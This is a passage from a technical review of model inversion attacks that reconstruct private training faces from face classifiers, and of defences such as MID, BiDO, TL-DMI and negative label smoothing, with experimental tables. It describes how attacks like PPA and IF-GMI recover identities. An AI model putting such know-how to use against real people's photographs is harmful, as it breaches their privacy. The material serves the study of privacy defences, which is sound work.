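Researchers have often observed that more accurate classifiers leak more. One reason, from the theorem by Zhang, Jia and colleagues, is that a classifier that relies more on people's appearance reveals more of it to an ideal attacker. If so, any training method that lowers accuracy will appear to protect privacy.

Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, ran a control that shows how large this effect can be. They trained undefended classifiers on FaceScrub and stopped some before they reached full accuracy. They then attacked the fully trained and early-stopped versions with PPA and with IF-GMI, a stronger attack that also adjusts features inside the generator. The table gives the results in per cent.

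| Network | Training | Test accuracy | PPA, first guess | PPA, top five | IF-GMI, first guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Full | 95.8 | 88.1 | 98.2 | 98.7 |
| ResNet-152 | Stopped early | 91.7 | 63.4 | 87.5 | 88.6 |
| ResNet-18 | Full | 95.0 | 90.3 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| ResNet-18 | Stopped early | 89.0 | 62.0 | 87.7 | 89.7 |

Stopping the ResNet-152 early, with no defence, lowered its test accuracy by 4.1 points and PPA's attack accuracy by 24.7 points. For the ResNet-18, the drops were 6.0 and 28.3 points. Attack accuracy therefore fell five or six points for each point of test accuracy lost.

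Much of this apparent protection disappears under the stronger attack, IF-GMI, whose accuracy fell by only 10.1 points for the ResNet-152 and 8.6 points for the ResNet-18. The early-stopped classifiers still held enough information for nearly nine in ten IF-GMI reconstructions to succeed, but PPA was worse at extracting it. The top-five results are consistent with this, because the evaluator ranked the intended person among its five most likely matches for about 87% of PPA's reconstructions from these classifiers.

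These rates give a rough way to judge Model C, which lost 4.7 points of test accuracy. At PPA's rates, that loss alone would lower attack accuracy by 22 to 28 points. Attack accuracy on Model C was only 8.2 points lower than on the undefended model, which would suggest that alignment was still helping the attacker. At IF-GMI's rates, the expected fall is 7 to 12 points, so lost accuracy would explain the result without any contribution from alignment. The two experiments also used different photographs, resolutions, networks and attacks, so this comparison cannot establish whether alignment affected the result.

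### How far the link between accuracy and leakage goes

The tendency for leakage to rise with accuracy is clearest when a developer trains the same network for different lengths of time. It is a poor guide to which of two different networks leaks more. In the control experiment, for example, the fully trained ResNet-152 was slightly more accurate than the ResNet-18 but leaked slightly less under PPA.

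A training method can also raise accuracy while lowering measured leakage. Mixup, which trains a classifier on blends of two photographs and their labels, is one example. Zhang, Lan and colleagues found that it raised a DenseNet-121's test accuracy on FaceScrub from 97.11% to 97.75%, while PPA's attack accuracy fell from 90.06% to 17.20%. The drop in attack accuracy is weaker evidence about how much information remains in the model, because Smith and colleagues recovered far more from a different network trained with Mixup after changing PPA's loss and step size.

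Torp and colleagues argue that test accuracy is mostly a proxy for something else. They fitted a linear regression to 18 classifiers, some undefended and others trained with one of three defences. The regression predicted attack accuracy from test accuracy and from robust accuracy at three sizes of adversarial change. The coefficient on test accuracy was −0.011, effectively zero, and the robust accuracies accounted for nearly all of the regression's predictive power.

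Test accuracy may still affect attack accuracy despite this result. The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.03 either side of the estimate, so it includes an effect of one point of attack accuracy for each point of test accuracy. The smallest adversarial change was also only one hundred-thousandth of the pixel range, and at that size robust accuracy is often almost the same as test accuracy. For the undefended ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, robust accuracy was 96.0% and test accuracy was 95.8%. The regression can therefore attribute the effect of test accuracy to robust accuracy.

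### Comparing a defence with the control

A fair test compares the defended classifier with an undefended one that has the same architecture, training photographs and test accuracy, under the same attack. Let $t_0$ be the test accuracy of the fully trained undefended model and $t_d$ that of the defended model. Let $A_0(t)$ be the attack accuracy against an undefended model with test accuracy $t$, and $A_d$ the attack accuracy against the defended model. The headline reduction in leakage then splits into two parts:

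$$A_0(t_0)-A_d=\underbrace{A_0(t_0)-A_0(t_d)}_{\text{lost accuracy}}+\underbrace{A_0(t_d)-A_d}_{\text{the defence itself}}$$

Suppose a defence lowers a ResNet-152's test accuracy on FaceScrub from 95.8% to 91.7% and PPA's attack accuracy from 88% to 63%. Early stopping achieves the same reductions, so the defence has no measurable benefit over early stopping. TL-DMI, which retrains only a network's later layers, did reduce leakage further. It had a test accuracy of 91.1% and an attack accuracy of 16.3%, about 47 points below the early-stopped model's.

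The two test accuracies need to match closely. Attack accuracy changes by about six points for each point of test accuracy, so a half-point mismatch could create a three-point difference in apparent protection. Torp and colleagues report one early-stopped model for each architecture. A developer who tests a defence at several strengths needs several stopping points, and repeated training runs would show how much the control varies.

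The control also has to be tested against every attack used on the defended model. An early-stopped model leaks much less under PPA than under IF-GMI, so comparing a defended model under PPA with the control under IF-GMI would exaggerate the protection. The effect may also differ in size on CelebA, which has fewer photographs of each person than FaceScrub.

### Reversing the objective

A defence based on this work would change the sign of the alignment term, so that training minimises

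$$L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \beta\,S$$

Here $S$ is the average alignment score of the input gradients. No published experiment appears to train a face classifier this way. Peng and colleagues' fine-tuned checkpoints all have higher alignment than the undefended models.

The most closely related method is anti-adversarial training (AT-AT), which Torp and colleagues introduced. It rewards a classifier for responding to nearly invisible changes to an image. It has no term that penalises alignment, so its results cannot show what the reversed objective would do.

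The undefended classifiers already score close to chance, so training can lower their scores only slightly before reaching it. The undefended FaceNet would need to go from 0.175 to 0.144, and the VGG16 is almost at chance already. Training could also push scores below chance, because a gradient at right angles to the tangent space scores zero. Smith and colleagues measured below-chance scores in several defended classifiers.

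An attack may still succeed when the alignment score is near zero, because the generator filters the gradient. A useful penalty would have to make the part that passes through the filter misleading or noisy, but the alignment score measures only the length of that part relative to the whole gradient.

The fall in accuracy as alignment rose does not mean that accuracy would improve if alignment fell. Suppose that ordinary training has reached a minimum of the cross-entropy loss, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights and $\nabla S$ is the slope of the alignment score. A small reward for alignment moves the weights by about $\beta H^{-1}\nabla S$, and a small penalty moves them equally far in the opposite direction. In both cases the loss rises by about

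$$\Delta L_{\mathrm{CE}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2\,\nabla S^\top H^{-1}\nabla S$$

Under this approximation, lowering alignment by a given amount increases the training loss as much as raising it by that amount. Test accuracy may behave differently. The formula also assumes that $H$ has an inverse, but large networks usually have directions in which the weights can move without changing the loss much, and moving along them might lower alignment with almost no increase in loss. Only an experiment can show whether this happens.

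The version of the objective that needs less compute would also leave a loophole, because training could add the shared function that Srinivas and Fleuret describe to every class score. If that function's gradient were large and pointed away from the face manifold, the summed gradient would score near zero, but an attacker using cross-entropy would receive exactly the same guidance as before. Penalizing the gradients of the differences between class scores would close the loophole.

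## Training trials: limiting what the model keeps about its inputs

A classifier needs very little of the information in a photograph to name the person in it. Picking one of 1,000 equally common people takes about 10 bits, while a high-resolution photograph holds some 150,000 numbers. Several research groups have therefore built defences that train the network to discard whatever it does not need for the name, reasoning that an attacker will then have less to reconstruct. In their trials, some of these defences hinder inversion a great deal, but it is much less certain that they do so by removing information.

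### Differential privacy protects photographs, not faces

Differential privacy already limits what a model keeps, but it does so one record at a time. A randomised training algorithm $M$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one record and any set $R$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(S)\in R]\le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(S')\in R]+\delta$$

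Developers usually do this for neural networks by capping each photograph's gradient during training and adding random noise. The model can still learn a face from many photographs.

Wang, Zhang and Jia (2020), in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization*, worked out how little the guarantee says about inversion. They imagine a developer who trains either on real data or on data in which the sensitive features have no connection with the labels. An attacker who cannot tell which of the two datasets produced the model has learned nothing from it about which face belongs to which name. The two datasets differ in all $n$ records, so the factor $e^\epsilon$ grows to $e^{n\epsilon}$. With $\delta = 0$, the attacker's advantage over having no information is at most

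$$\frac{e^{n\epsilon}-1}{e^{n\epsilon}+1}$$

With CelebA's 27,034 training photographs, limiting the advantage to 0.1 would require an $\epsilon$ of about 0.000007, but published models commonly use values between 1 and 10. At those values the bound is practically 1, so it rules nothing out. Wang and colleagues conclude that an $\epsilon$ small enough to help would make the model useless.

An attack may fail even when the privacy guarantee is too weak to rule it out. The bound is tight because some differentially private algorithm reaches it, but a particular noisy training run may leak much less. Hiding one person is also easier than hiding the link between all faces and names. It involves about 27 photographs, so the factor is $e^{27\epsilon}$, which is still about 500 billion at $\epsilon = 1$.

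Experiments support this. Wang and colleagues tuned two CelebA classifiers to nearly equal test accuracy, 81.4% with differential privacy and 80.8% with their own defence. Reconstructions from the differentially private model kept many of the person's facial features, while those from the other model looked almost completely different from the person. The comparison uses only a few pictures, so it is only suggestive. Dibbo, Breuer and colleagues (2024) tested stronger noise in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Sparse Coding Architectures*. Their differentially private classifier reached 62.1% accuracy on CelebA, against 77.9% with no defence. They also tested another defence, BiDO, which kept accuracy at 72.8% and still made the reconstructions slightly less similar to the private photographs.

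### MID: a price on information about the input

Wang and colleagues' own defence is MID, the mutual information defence. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. An inversion attack exploits the link between a model's input $X$ and its prediction $\hat Y$, so they add the mutual information between the two to the training loss:

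$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(y,f_\theta(x))\big]+\lambda\, I(X;\hat Y), \qquad I(X;\hat Y)=H(\hat Y)-H(\hat Y\mid X)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Lowering $H(\hat Y)$ makes the predictions for different photographs more alike, while raising $H(\hat Y\mid X)$ makes the prediction for the same photograph vary at random. Both changes make it harder to work back from a prediction to a photograph.

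Nobody can compute this quantity exactly for a deep network on images, so MID penalises an upper bound. MID makes one hidden layer $Z$ random. For each photograph, the network produces a mean $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$ for every entry of $Z$, then draws the entry from a distribution with that mean and spread. The prediction depends on the photograph only through $Z$, and processing $Z$ further cannot add information about the photograph, so $I(X;\hat Y)\le I(X;Z)$.

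The overall distribution of $Z$, $p(z)$, is still unknown. The variational method replaces it with a fixed distribution $r(z)$, normally a standard Gaussian:

$$I(X;Z)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\Vert\,r(z)\big)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\tfrac12\sum_i\big(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-\log\sigma_i^2-1\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The inequality holds because the two sides differ by the divergence between $p(z)$ and $r(z)$, which is never negative. The penalty is zero when every photograph gives means of 0 and spreads of 1, in which case $Z$ carries no information. To tell people apart, the network has to move the means or shrink the spreads, and either change raises the penalty.

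The penalty treats a bit about the person's identity the same as a bit about the lighting, which creates a conflict with the classification loss. *Bilateral Dependency Optimization* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this on a face classifier by penalising the dependence between input and output at two strengths. Test accuracy was about 85% at the lower strength and about 0.15% at four times that strength. The paper used a different measure of dependence from MID's, so the result illustrates the conflict but does not show where MID would fail. In principle, the conflict need not arise until the penalty starts to reduce the 10 or so bits that identify the person.

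In the 2020 trial, Wang and colleagues attacked a VGG16 trained on 64-by-64-pixel CelebA photographs, using the original generator-based attack of Zhang, Jia and colleagues, which later papers call GMI. They trained three models at each setting and plotted attack accuracy against test accuracy. At the same test accuracy, attack accuracy was well below that of differential privacy when the classifier was trained with MID. Differential privacy was the only other defence they tested on this classifier.

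### BiDO: less about the photograph, more about the label

BiDO, short for bilateral dependency optimisation, moves the penalty from the output to the hidden layers and adds a counterweight. For hidden layers $Z_1,\dots,Z_M$, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[\lambda_x\,d(X,Z_j)-\lambda_y\,d(Z_j,Y)\big]$$

where $Y$ is the label and $d$ measures dependence. The $\lambda_x$ term lowers the dependence between the photographs and each hidden layer, to cut redundant detail that an attacker could use. The $\lambda_y$ term raises the dependence between each hidden layer and the label, to keep the network accurate.

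In the better of its two versions, $d$ is HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion. For a batch of $N$ photographs, let $K$ be a table in which the entry $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of photographs $i$ and $j$, and let $L$ be the same table for their hidden representations. The estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}=\frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(KHLH)$$

The matrix $H$ subtracts the row and column averages. The estimate is large when similar photographs also have similar hidden representations. With a suitable similarity function, the true HSIC is zero only if the two variables are independent. Peng and colleagues use a Gaussian similarity, $\exp(-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, and set the width $\sigma$ to $5\sqrt d$ for a variable with $d$ entries.

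A 2022 study compared BiDO with MID on the same kind of low-resolution VGG16. It used GMI and KED-MI, a stronger attack that trains its generator using the target model's predictions. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Defence | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy, GMI | Attack accuracy, KED-MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 86.2 | 16.7 | 75.9 |
| MID, weak | 78.7 | 15.7 | 69.6 |
| MID, medium | 68.4 | 12.4 | 54.7 |
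| MID, strong | 53.9 | 8.1 | 32.7 |
| BiDO, weak | 80.4 | 6.5 | 46.5 |
| BiDO, medium | 70.3 | 3.1 | 31.0 |
| BiDO, strong | 53.5 | 1.7 | 16.9 |

BiDO beats MID at every level of accuracy, but the settings behind these rows complicate the explanation. The three BiDO models share the same input penalty, $\lambda_x = 0.05$, and differ only in the label weight $\lambda_y$, which rises from 0.5 to 1 to 2.5. Raising this weight lowered both accuracy and leakage, even though the label term is meant to protect accuracy. Peng and colleagues note that a larger ratio of $\lambda_y$ to $\lambda_x$ typically makes a weaker classifier and thus a weaker attack.

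With the input penalty alone, at $\lambda_x = 0.1$, the network learned nothing and scored 0.83%. With the label term alone, test accuracy was 64.7% and KED-MI succeeded 27.5% of the time. With both terms, these figures were 76.4% and 31.4%. Adding the input penalty to the label term thus improved the trade-off by recovering nearly 12 points of test accuracy, although the attack's success rate rose by about 4 points.

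The undefended baseline was also unstable. In the same set of tests, another undefended VGG16 scored 85.3%, less than a point below the one in the table, but KED-MI reached only 62.7% against it, compared with 75.9% against the one in the table. Measured from this second baseline, BiDO's weak setting reduces leakage by 16 points instead of 29.

A BiDO classifier also tends to be overconfident about strangers, which is a security problem in its own right. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unknown-Aware Bilateral Dependency Optimization for Defending Against Model Inversion Attacks*, attribute this to the compression. A network that learns only what separates the people on its list gradually loses what separates them from everyone else. Their extension, BiDO+, takes a classifier already trained with BiDO and continues training with an extra loss on auxiliary images of outsiders. One version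 minimises confidence on those images. In its standard form, this loss for an outsider's image $x'$ is

$$-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\log y_j(x')$$

which is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over all $C$ people. The other version separates insiders from outsiders by an energy score computed from all the logits. Peng and colleagues report that BiDO+ recognises outsiders far better than BiDO at comparable test accuracy, and resists inversion at least as well. The better resistance may owe something to the outsiders themselves, because the faces from which an attacker starts are also strangers' faces, and BiDO+ changes how the classifier responds to them.

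Their paper also proves that, under mild assumptions, a network exists that classifies well while its hidden layers are nearly independent of its inputs. The two aims are therefore compatible in principle, but the proof does not show that training will find such a network.

### TL-DMI: freezing the early layers

Transfer learning offers a way to limit what the private photographs teach a network without any penalty. Developers usually adjust all of a network's pretrained weights on the private faces. TL-DMI, which Ho, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Robustness*, introduced, adjusts only the later ones. If $E$ is the early part of the network and $C$ the later part, the second stage of training solves

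$$\min_{\theta_C}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(y,\,C(E(x))\big)\big]\quad\text{with }\theta_E\text{ fixed at its pretrained values}$$

The loss is ordinary cross-entropy. The only new setting is the layer at which the frozen part ends.

Ho and colleagues support the choice of early layers with Fisher information, which measures how sharply a model's likelihood depends on a weight $\theta$:

$$F=\mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{\partial^2}{\partial\theta^2}\log p(y\mid x;\theta)\right]$$

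They averaged this over the weights in each layer of a conventionally trained VGG16, once for classification and once for inversion. For inversion, they replaced the likelihood with the distance, in the network's last hidden layer, between a reconstruction and the average private photograph of the same person. The last layers mattered most for classification and the first few for inversion.

The analysis is consistent with the defence but does not show that the reasoning behind it is correct. Fisher information measures sensitivity, and a sensitive weight need not store anything private. Early layers detect edges and patches of colour, and every later calculation about an image, including the distance used here, depends on them. That general role alone could explain why they matter for inversion.

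The number of frozen weights is also a poor measure of the defence's effect. Early layers are small, so when Ho and colleagues froze them in a ResNet-34, they still trained 21.14 million of its 21.5 million weights, about 98%, on private data. Attack accuracy nevertheless fell from 39.4% to 23.7%. Their main hypothesis is that a model holds less private information when fewer of its weights are fitted to private data. But a 2% reduction in those weights can hardly explain the drop by storage capacity alone, so it must matter which weights are frozen.

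The trials were broader than those of earlier defences, covering nine architectures and seven attacks. The table shows three of the comparisons with BiDO, giving test accuracy and then attack accuracy in per cent. LOMMA is an improved low-resolution attack.

| Target model and attack | Undefended | BiDO | TL-DMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 on CelebA, LOMMA | 89.0 / 95.7 | 80.4 / 70.5 | 83.4 / 75.7 |
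| ResNet-18 on FaceScrub, PPA | 94.2 / 88.5 | 91.3 / 76.6 | 91.1 / 22.4 |
| ResNet-101 on FaceScrub, PPA | 94.9 / 83.0 | 90.3 / 67.3 | 90.1 / 31.8 |

Ho and colleagues score each defence by how many points of attack accuracy it removes for each point of test accuracy lost. On the two ResNets, BiDO removed about 4 and 3.5 points, and TL-DMI about 21 and 11. In other researchers' experiments, stopping the training of an undefended classifier early removed five or six, so of the two defences, only TL-DMI clearly does better than early stopping alone.

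They also checked whether lost accuracy could explain the protection, by attacking checkpoints from each kind of training at similar test accuracy. At about 91% test accuracy, attack accuracy was 91.7% for the fully trained ResNet-18 and 22.4% for the one partly frozen under TL-DMI. Torp, Smith and Breuer later found 62% for an early-stopped ResNet-18 at 89.0% test accuracy, which is 30 points below the fully trained model's figure but still far above TL-DMI's. For the VGG16 under KED-MI, TL-DMI reduced attack accuracy by only about a third at equal test accuracy.

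### Sparse coding: a filter built into the network

Dibbo and colleagues changed the architecture. After the input and after each of the next few layers, they insert a sparse-coding layer, which approximates what it receives with a small number of patterns from a learned dictionary $\Omega$. For an input $\mathcal X$ it finds the code $\mathcal R$ that solves

$$\min_{\mathcal R}\;\tfrac12\lVert \mathcal X-\mathcal R\circledast\Omega\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathcal R\rVert_1$$

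The operation $\circledast$ reconstructs the input from the code. The first term favors an accurate reconstruction and the second favors using few patterns, so fine detail is lost. Repeating the layer is meant to stop later parts of the network from restoring what an earlier layer removed.

On CelebA, the sparsest setting reduced test accuracy from 77.9% to 72.3%. Under a version of the Plug and Play Attack, it reduced structural similarity between reconstructions and private photographs, which is 1 for identical images, from 0.718 to 0.440. Similarity was 0.514 with BiDO and 0.527 with MID, at slightly higher accuracy than the sparse network. These scores compare images pixel by pixel or patch by patch, so they are weak evidence of whether anyone could recognise the face. An attack that recovers a person's likeness in a new pose can score badly. The target networks were much simpler than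 a ResNet, and Torp and colleagues left the sparse method out of their comparison because they found it impractical at high resolution.

### The defences under one roof

By 2024 each defence had its own trial, with its own networks and often its own attack. Torp and colleagues retrained three of the defences on FaceScrub at 224 by 224 pixels and attacked every model with both PPA and the stronger IF-GMI. The figures are percentages.

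| Defence | ResNet-152: test | PPA | IF-GMI | ResNet-18: test | PPA | IF-GMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.8 | 88.2 | 98.7 | 95.0 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| MID | 95.0 | 39.1 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 71.4 | 77.6 |
| BiDO | 92.8 | 78.0 | 93.7 | 88.4 | 53.0 | 78.2 |
| TL-DMI | 91.1 | 19.0 | 42.0 | 90.6 | 24.0 | 51.5 |

The advantage BiDO showed over MID in 2022 disappears on the larger network, the ResNet-152. There, BiDO lowered test accuracy by 3 points and PPA's attack accuracy by 10. Early stopping would have lowered attack accuracy by about 18 points for the same loss of test accuracy, so BiDO probably left this model more exposed than an undefended model of equal accuracy. BiDO did somewhat better on the ResNet-18, where leakage was lower than the lost accuracy predicts, by a few points under PPA and about ten under IF-GMI. Torp and colleagues used the weights that had worked for the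 VGG16, $\lambda_x = 0.05$ and $\lambda_y = 0.5$. Since BiDO needs careful tuning for each architecture, other weights may work better on ResNets.

MID did far better than its old results suggested. On the ResNet-152, it lowered attack accuracy by 49 points and test accuracy by less than one. Part of the improvement may come from tuning, because Torp and colleagues lowered MID's learning rate after finding that this strengthened the defence. MID did less well on the ResNet-18, where it lowered attack accuracy by 19 points and test accuracy by 2.6. IF-GMI also did no better than PPA against the MID-trained ResNet-152, though it did much better than PPA against every other model of that size in the table. MID's extra layer adds random noise to the model's output, which may have disturbed both attacks in the same way, so the ResNet-152 result needs checking with an attack designed for MID.

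TL-DMI has the lowest leakage under PPA on both networks. Torp and colleagues report 19.0% for the ResNet-152 in this comparison and 16.3% in another in the same paper, a negligible difference compared with the 63% for their early-stopped control. Under IF-GMI, TL-DMI's leakage more than doubles to 42%, slightly above MID's 39.1%. TL-DMI therefore hides less than its low PPA score suggested, although 42% is still less than half of what IF-GMI recovers from the early-stopped model.

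### Does less dependence mean less leakage?

If these defences work by weakening the dependence between photographs and hidden layers, a measure of that dependence should fall when leakage falls. Torp and colleagues used the BiDO code to compute one such measure, HSIC, after each of the four main blocks of the ResNet-152s.

| Model | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | PPA attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
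| Undefended | 71.7 | 72.3 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 88.2 |
| MID | 71.5 | 72.6 | 72.8 | 62.0 | 39.1 |
| BiDO | 73.7 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 73.6 | 78.0 |
| TL-DMI | 71.7 | 72.5 | 72.9 | 72.6 | 19.0 |
| BiDO, small input penalty only | 2.2 | 1.3 | 9.3 | 71.8 | 81.5 |

TL-DMI, which leaked least under PPA, has the same HSIC as an undefended model. MID lowers HSIC only in the last block. BiDO raises it slightly, even though its loss function includes a term that penalises HSIC, probably because the label term has ten times the weight. The label term groups photographs of the same person together in the hidden layers, which itself makes those layers depend on the photograph.

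In the last row, Torp and colleagues tried to make BiDO work as its designers intended by removing the label term and cutting the input penalty to 0.001. Test accuracy was 94.0%, and HSIC collapsed in the first three blocks, but attack accuracy was still 81.5%. At the rate found with early stopping, losing 1.8 points of test accuracy would by itself have lowered attack accuracy to about 77%. The ResNet-18 results were similar, with 94.3% test accuracy and 81.7% attack accuracy.

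This is the most direct test of the theory behind BiDO, but it has weaknesses. Torp and colleagues ran the attack on only 75 of the 530 people in this case. If reconstructions of the same person succeed or fail together, the figure could be off by about nine points either way. HSIC also hardly changed in the last block, just before the network outputs a name, and the attacker's gradient passes through that block first.

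HSIC is also an imperfect stand-in for information. With the published width of $5\sqrt d$, two photographs whose pixel values typically differ by a quarter of the available range have a similarity of 0.995. Nearly all pairs therefore look almost identical, and the estimate responds mainly to linear relationships. The estimate also depends on scale. Dividing every value in a hidden layer by 10 cuts it about a hundredfold but loses no information, because the next layer can multiply by 10 again. A network trained with an HSIC penalty could therefore lower the estimate without discarding any information about its inputs.

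The reported HSIC values near 72 must come from a different scaling in the code, because the published formula with Gaussian similarities cannot give much more than 1. BiDO's eight values across the two networks all lie between 73.6 and 73.8, so the measure may have reached a ceiling and stopped distinguishing between models. Torp and colleagues also caution that BiDO relies on an estimate of HSIC, and that optimising such an estimate is not always the best way to detect dependence. Their results are strong evidence that HSIC, as this field computes it, does not predict leakage, but weaker evidence about information in the ordinary sense, which nobody has measured in these models.

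### A model that memorises everything

Torp and colleagues then tested the opposite extreme, training networks that had to memorise. They randomly shuffled the names on the FaceScrub training photographs, so a network could fit the data only by learning each photograph's label individually. The ResNet-152 labelled 99.6% of its training photographs correctly and 0.1% of the test photographs, about the level of guessing.

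PPA failed against this model. Attack accuracy has no clear meaning when each label covers a random mixture of people, so the comparison uses the feature distance to photographs with the same label. That distance was 1.25, compared with 0.77 for the normally trained model. The numbers for the ResNet-18 were almost the same.

This refutes the claim that the more a model memorises, the more an inversion attack recovers, but it does not show that a memorising model is private. PPA looks for a face that the model strongly associates with a label, and it succeeds when the photographs under that label show the same face. After shuffling, each label has about 64 photographs of almost as many different people, so PPA has no shared face to find. An attack that looks for individual images might still recover the photographs from the weights, and testing with PPA would not reveal this.

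### A model that never saw most of the picture

The last experiment removes information before training starts. Torp and colleagues placed a layer in front of a network, with one adjustable weight for each colour value of each pixel, and trained it with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful pixels to zero. They then discarded the network and trained a new one on photographs with all pixels blacked out except those with nonzero weights. The ResNet-152 received 2.2% of the pixels, the same ones in every photograph.

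| Model | Test accuracy | PPA | IF-GMI | Distance to nearest photograph, PPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, stopped early | 91.7 | 63.4 | 88.6 | 0.852 |
| ResNet-152, 2.2% of pixels | 91.0 | 59.2 | 86.0 | 0.819 |
| ResNet-18, stopped early | 89.0 | 62.0 | 89.7 | 0.840 |
| ResNet-18, 2.8% of pixels | 89.2 | 54.6 | 79.7 | 0.844 |

The missing pixels gave the ResNet-152 almost no protection. Attack accuracy was about as low as would be expected from the model's slightly lower test accuracy, and the reconstructions were closer to the real photographs, by the distance measure, than those from the early-stopped model. The ResNet-18 showed a modest benefit of 7 points under PPA and 10 under IF-GMI.

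These figures are strong evidence against relying on one kind of privacy guarantee. Some recent theoretical work bounds how precisely an attacker can estimate the training data, assuming the attacker's estimates are unbiased, meaning correct on average. The guarantee is strongest for a pixel that never reached the model, because no unbiased estimate of it exists. But the assumption rules out prior knowledge, and an inversion attacker has a great deal of it from a generator trained on public faces. The model provides enough information to single out a person, and the generator fills in skin, hair and the rest of the face.

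The experiment is weaker evidence about whether information matters at all. A mask that keeps 2.2% of the pixels still keeps about 1,100, as many as a 33 by 33 picture, and neighbouring pixels in a face are so alike that the lost ones were largely redundant. Torp and colleagues also chose the positions that were useful for telling people apart, and the test accuracy of 91% confirms that most of the identifying information got through. Removing that information might well stop the attack, but the classifier would lose its accuracy too.

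The TL-DMI model was trained on whole images and leaked 16.3%, compared with 59.2% for the masked ResNet-152, at nearly the same test accuracy. The features a network learns to rely on evidently matter more than how much of each image it is trained on. Torp and colleagues attribute the protection to patterns that work well for classification but are invisible to people.

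## Training trials: disrupting the attacker's gradient

A face classifier must keep some identifying information to recognize people, but a developer can try to make that information harder for an attacker to recover. Negative label smoothing changes the training targets, Trap-MID plants decoys, RoLSS removes some of the network's internal connections, and LoFt narrows the network's last layers.

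These defences are meant to disrupt the attacker's gradient, so a failed attack is especially weak evidence that the information is missing from the classifier. Their trials test one set of attack settings, and a different loss or step size might have worked better.

### Training targets above one

Label smoothing mixes the ordinary training target, 1 for the right person $c$ and 0 for everyone else, with an even spread over all $C$ people. The smoothing factor $\alpha$ sets the proportions:

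$$q_c = 1-\alpha+\frac{\alpha}{C},\qquad q_j=\frac{\alpha}{C}\quad\text{for } j\neq c$$

Developers normally use a positive factor such as 0.1, which often makes classifiers more accurate and less overconfident. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting also tried negative factors in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*. With $\alpha=-0.05$ and the 530 people of FaceScrub,

$$q_c = 1.05-\frac{0.05}{530}\approx 1.0499,\qquad q_j=-\frac{0.05}{530}\approx -0.000094$$

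The targets still sum to 1, but no probability can reach 1.0499. The slope of the loss with respect to the right person's logit is still the predicted probability minus the target, which gives these values for 530 people:

| Confidence in the right person | Ordinary target | Smoothing of −0.05 | Smoothing of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.55 | −0.40 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.15 | −0.0002 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.06 | +0.09 |
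| 0.9999 | −0.0001 | −0.05 | +0.10 |

Training raises the correct class's logit as long as the loss has a negative slope with respect to it. With the ordinary target, this slope approaches zero as confidence grows, but with negative smoothing its magnitude never drops below about 0.05. The slope for every other class, $y_j+0.000094$, is always positive, so training also keeps lowering those logits.

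This loss has no minimum. Suppose every rival's logit is $m$ below the right person's. Once the confidence is near 1, the loss is about $-0.05m$, so widening the gap by 1 lowers the loss by another 0.05. The confidence is 0.977 at a gap of 10 and about a millionth short of 1 at a gap of 20, but the gap keeps growing until training stops. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting began training without smoothing and phased in the negative factor so that the network would not get stuck early on.

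### Why positive smoothing can help an attacker

With a factor of 0.1, the slope changes sign at a confidence of 0.9002. The loss is lowest when the right person's logit exceeds each other person's by $\ln(0.9002/0.000189)\approx 8.5$. Every photograph of a person has this same target gap to each of the 529 other people. Training therefore pulls the photographs of one person close together in the last hidden layer and moves them away from everyone else's, which gives an attacker a clearer signal.

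A small experiment with three classes of points on a plane shows the effect. The attacker started from a point in one class and followed the gradient until the network was 95% confident that the point belonged to another class. With ordinary targets, this took 763 steps and ended 3.23 units from the nearest training point. With positive smoothing, it took 3,113 steps but ended only 0.65 units away, because the network was confident only near its training data. With negative smoothing, the network was confident almost everywhere except at the boundaries between classes, and the attack stopped after 53 steps, far from the training data.

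Positive smoothing raised a ResNet-152's test accuracy on CelebA from 87.1% to 95.1% and PPA's attack accuracy from 81.8% to 92.9%. The average feature distance fell from 0.74 to 0.61, less than the average distance between two real photographs of the same person.

Positive smoothing may increase leakage mainly because it produces a more accurate classifier. On CelebA, a model trained with positive smoothing and stopped early, at 86.8% test accuracy, had an attack accuracy of 76.6%, below the 81.8% for the fully trained model without smoothing. On FaceScrub, attack accuracy was similar for two early-stopped models with about 92% test accuracy, at 87.2% with positive smoothing and 89.7% without. The attacks on early-stopped models covered only 50 people each, so differences of a few points mean little.

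### The trial of negative smoothing

The main trial attacked ResNet-152 classifiers using PPA with its standard settings. The table gives the results on FaceScrub, with accuracies in per cent.

| Smoothing factor | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.4 | 95.2 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 94.9 | 94.3 | 0.71 |
| −0.005 | 94.0 | 80.7 | 0.82 |
| −0.01 | 93.8 | 59.9 | 0.92 |
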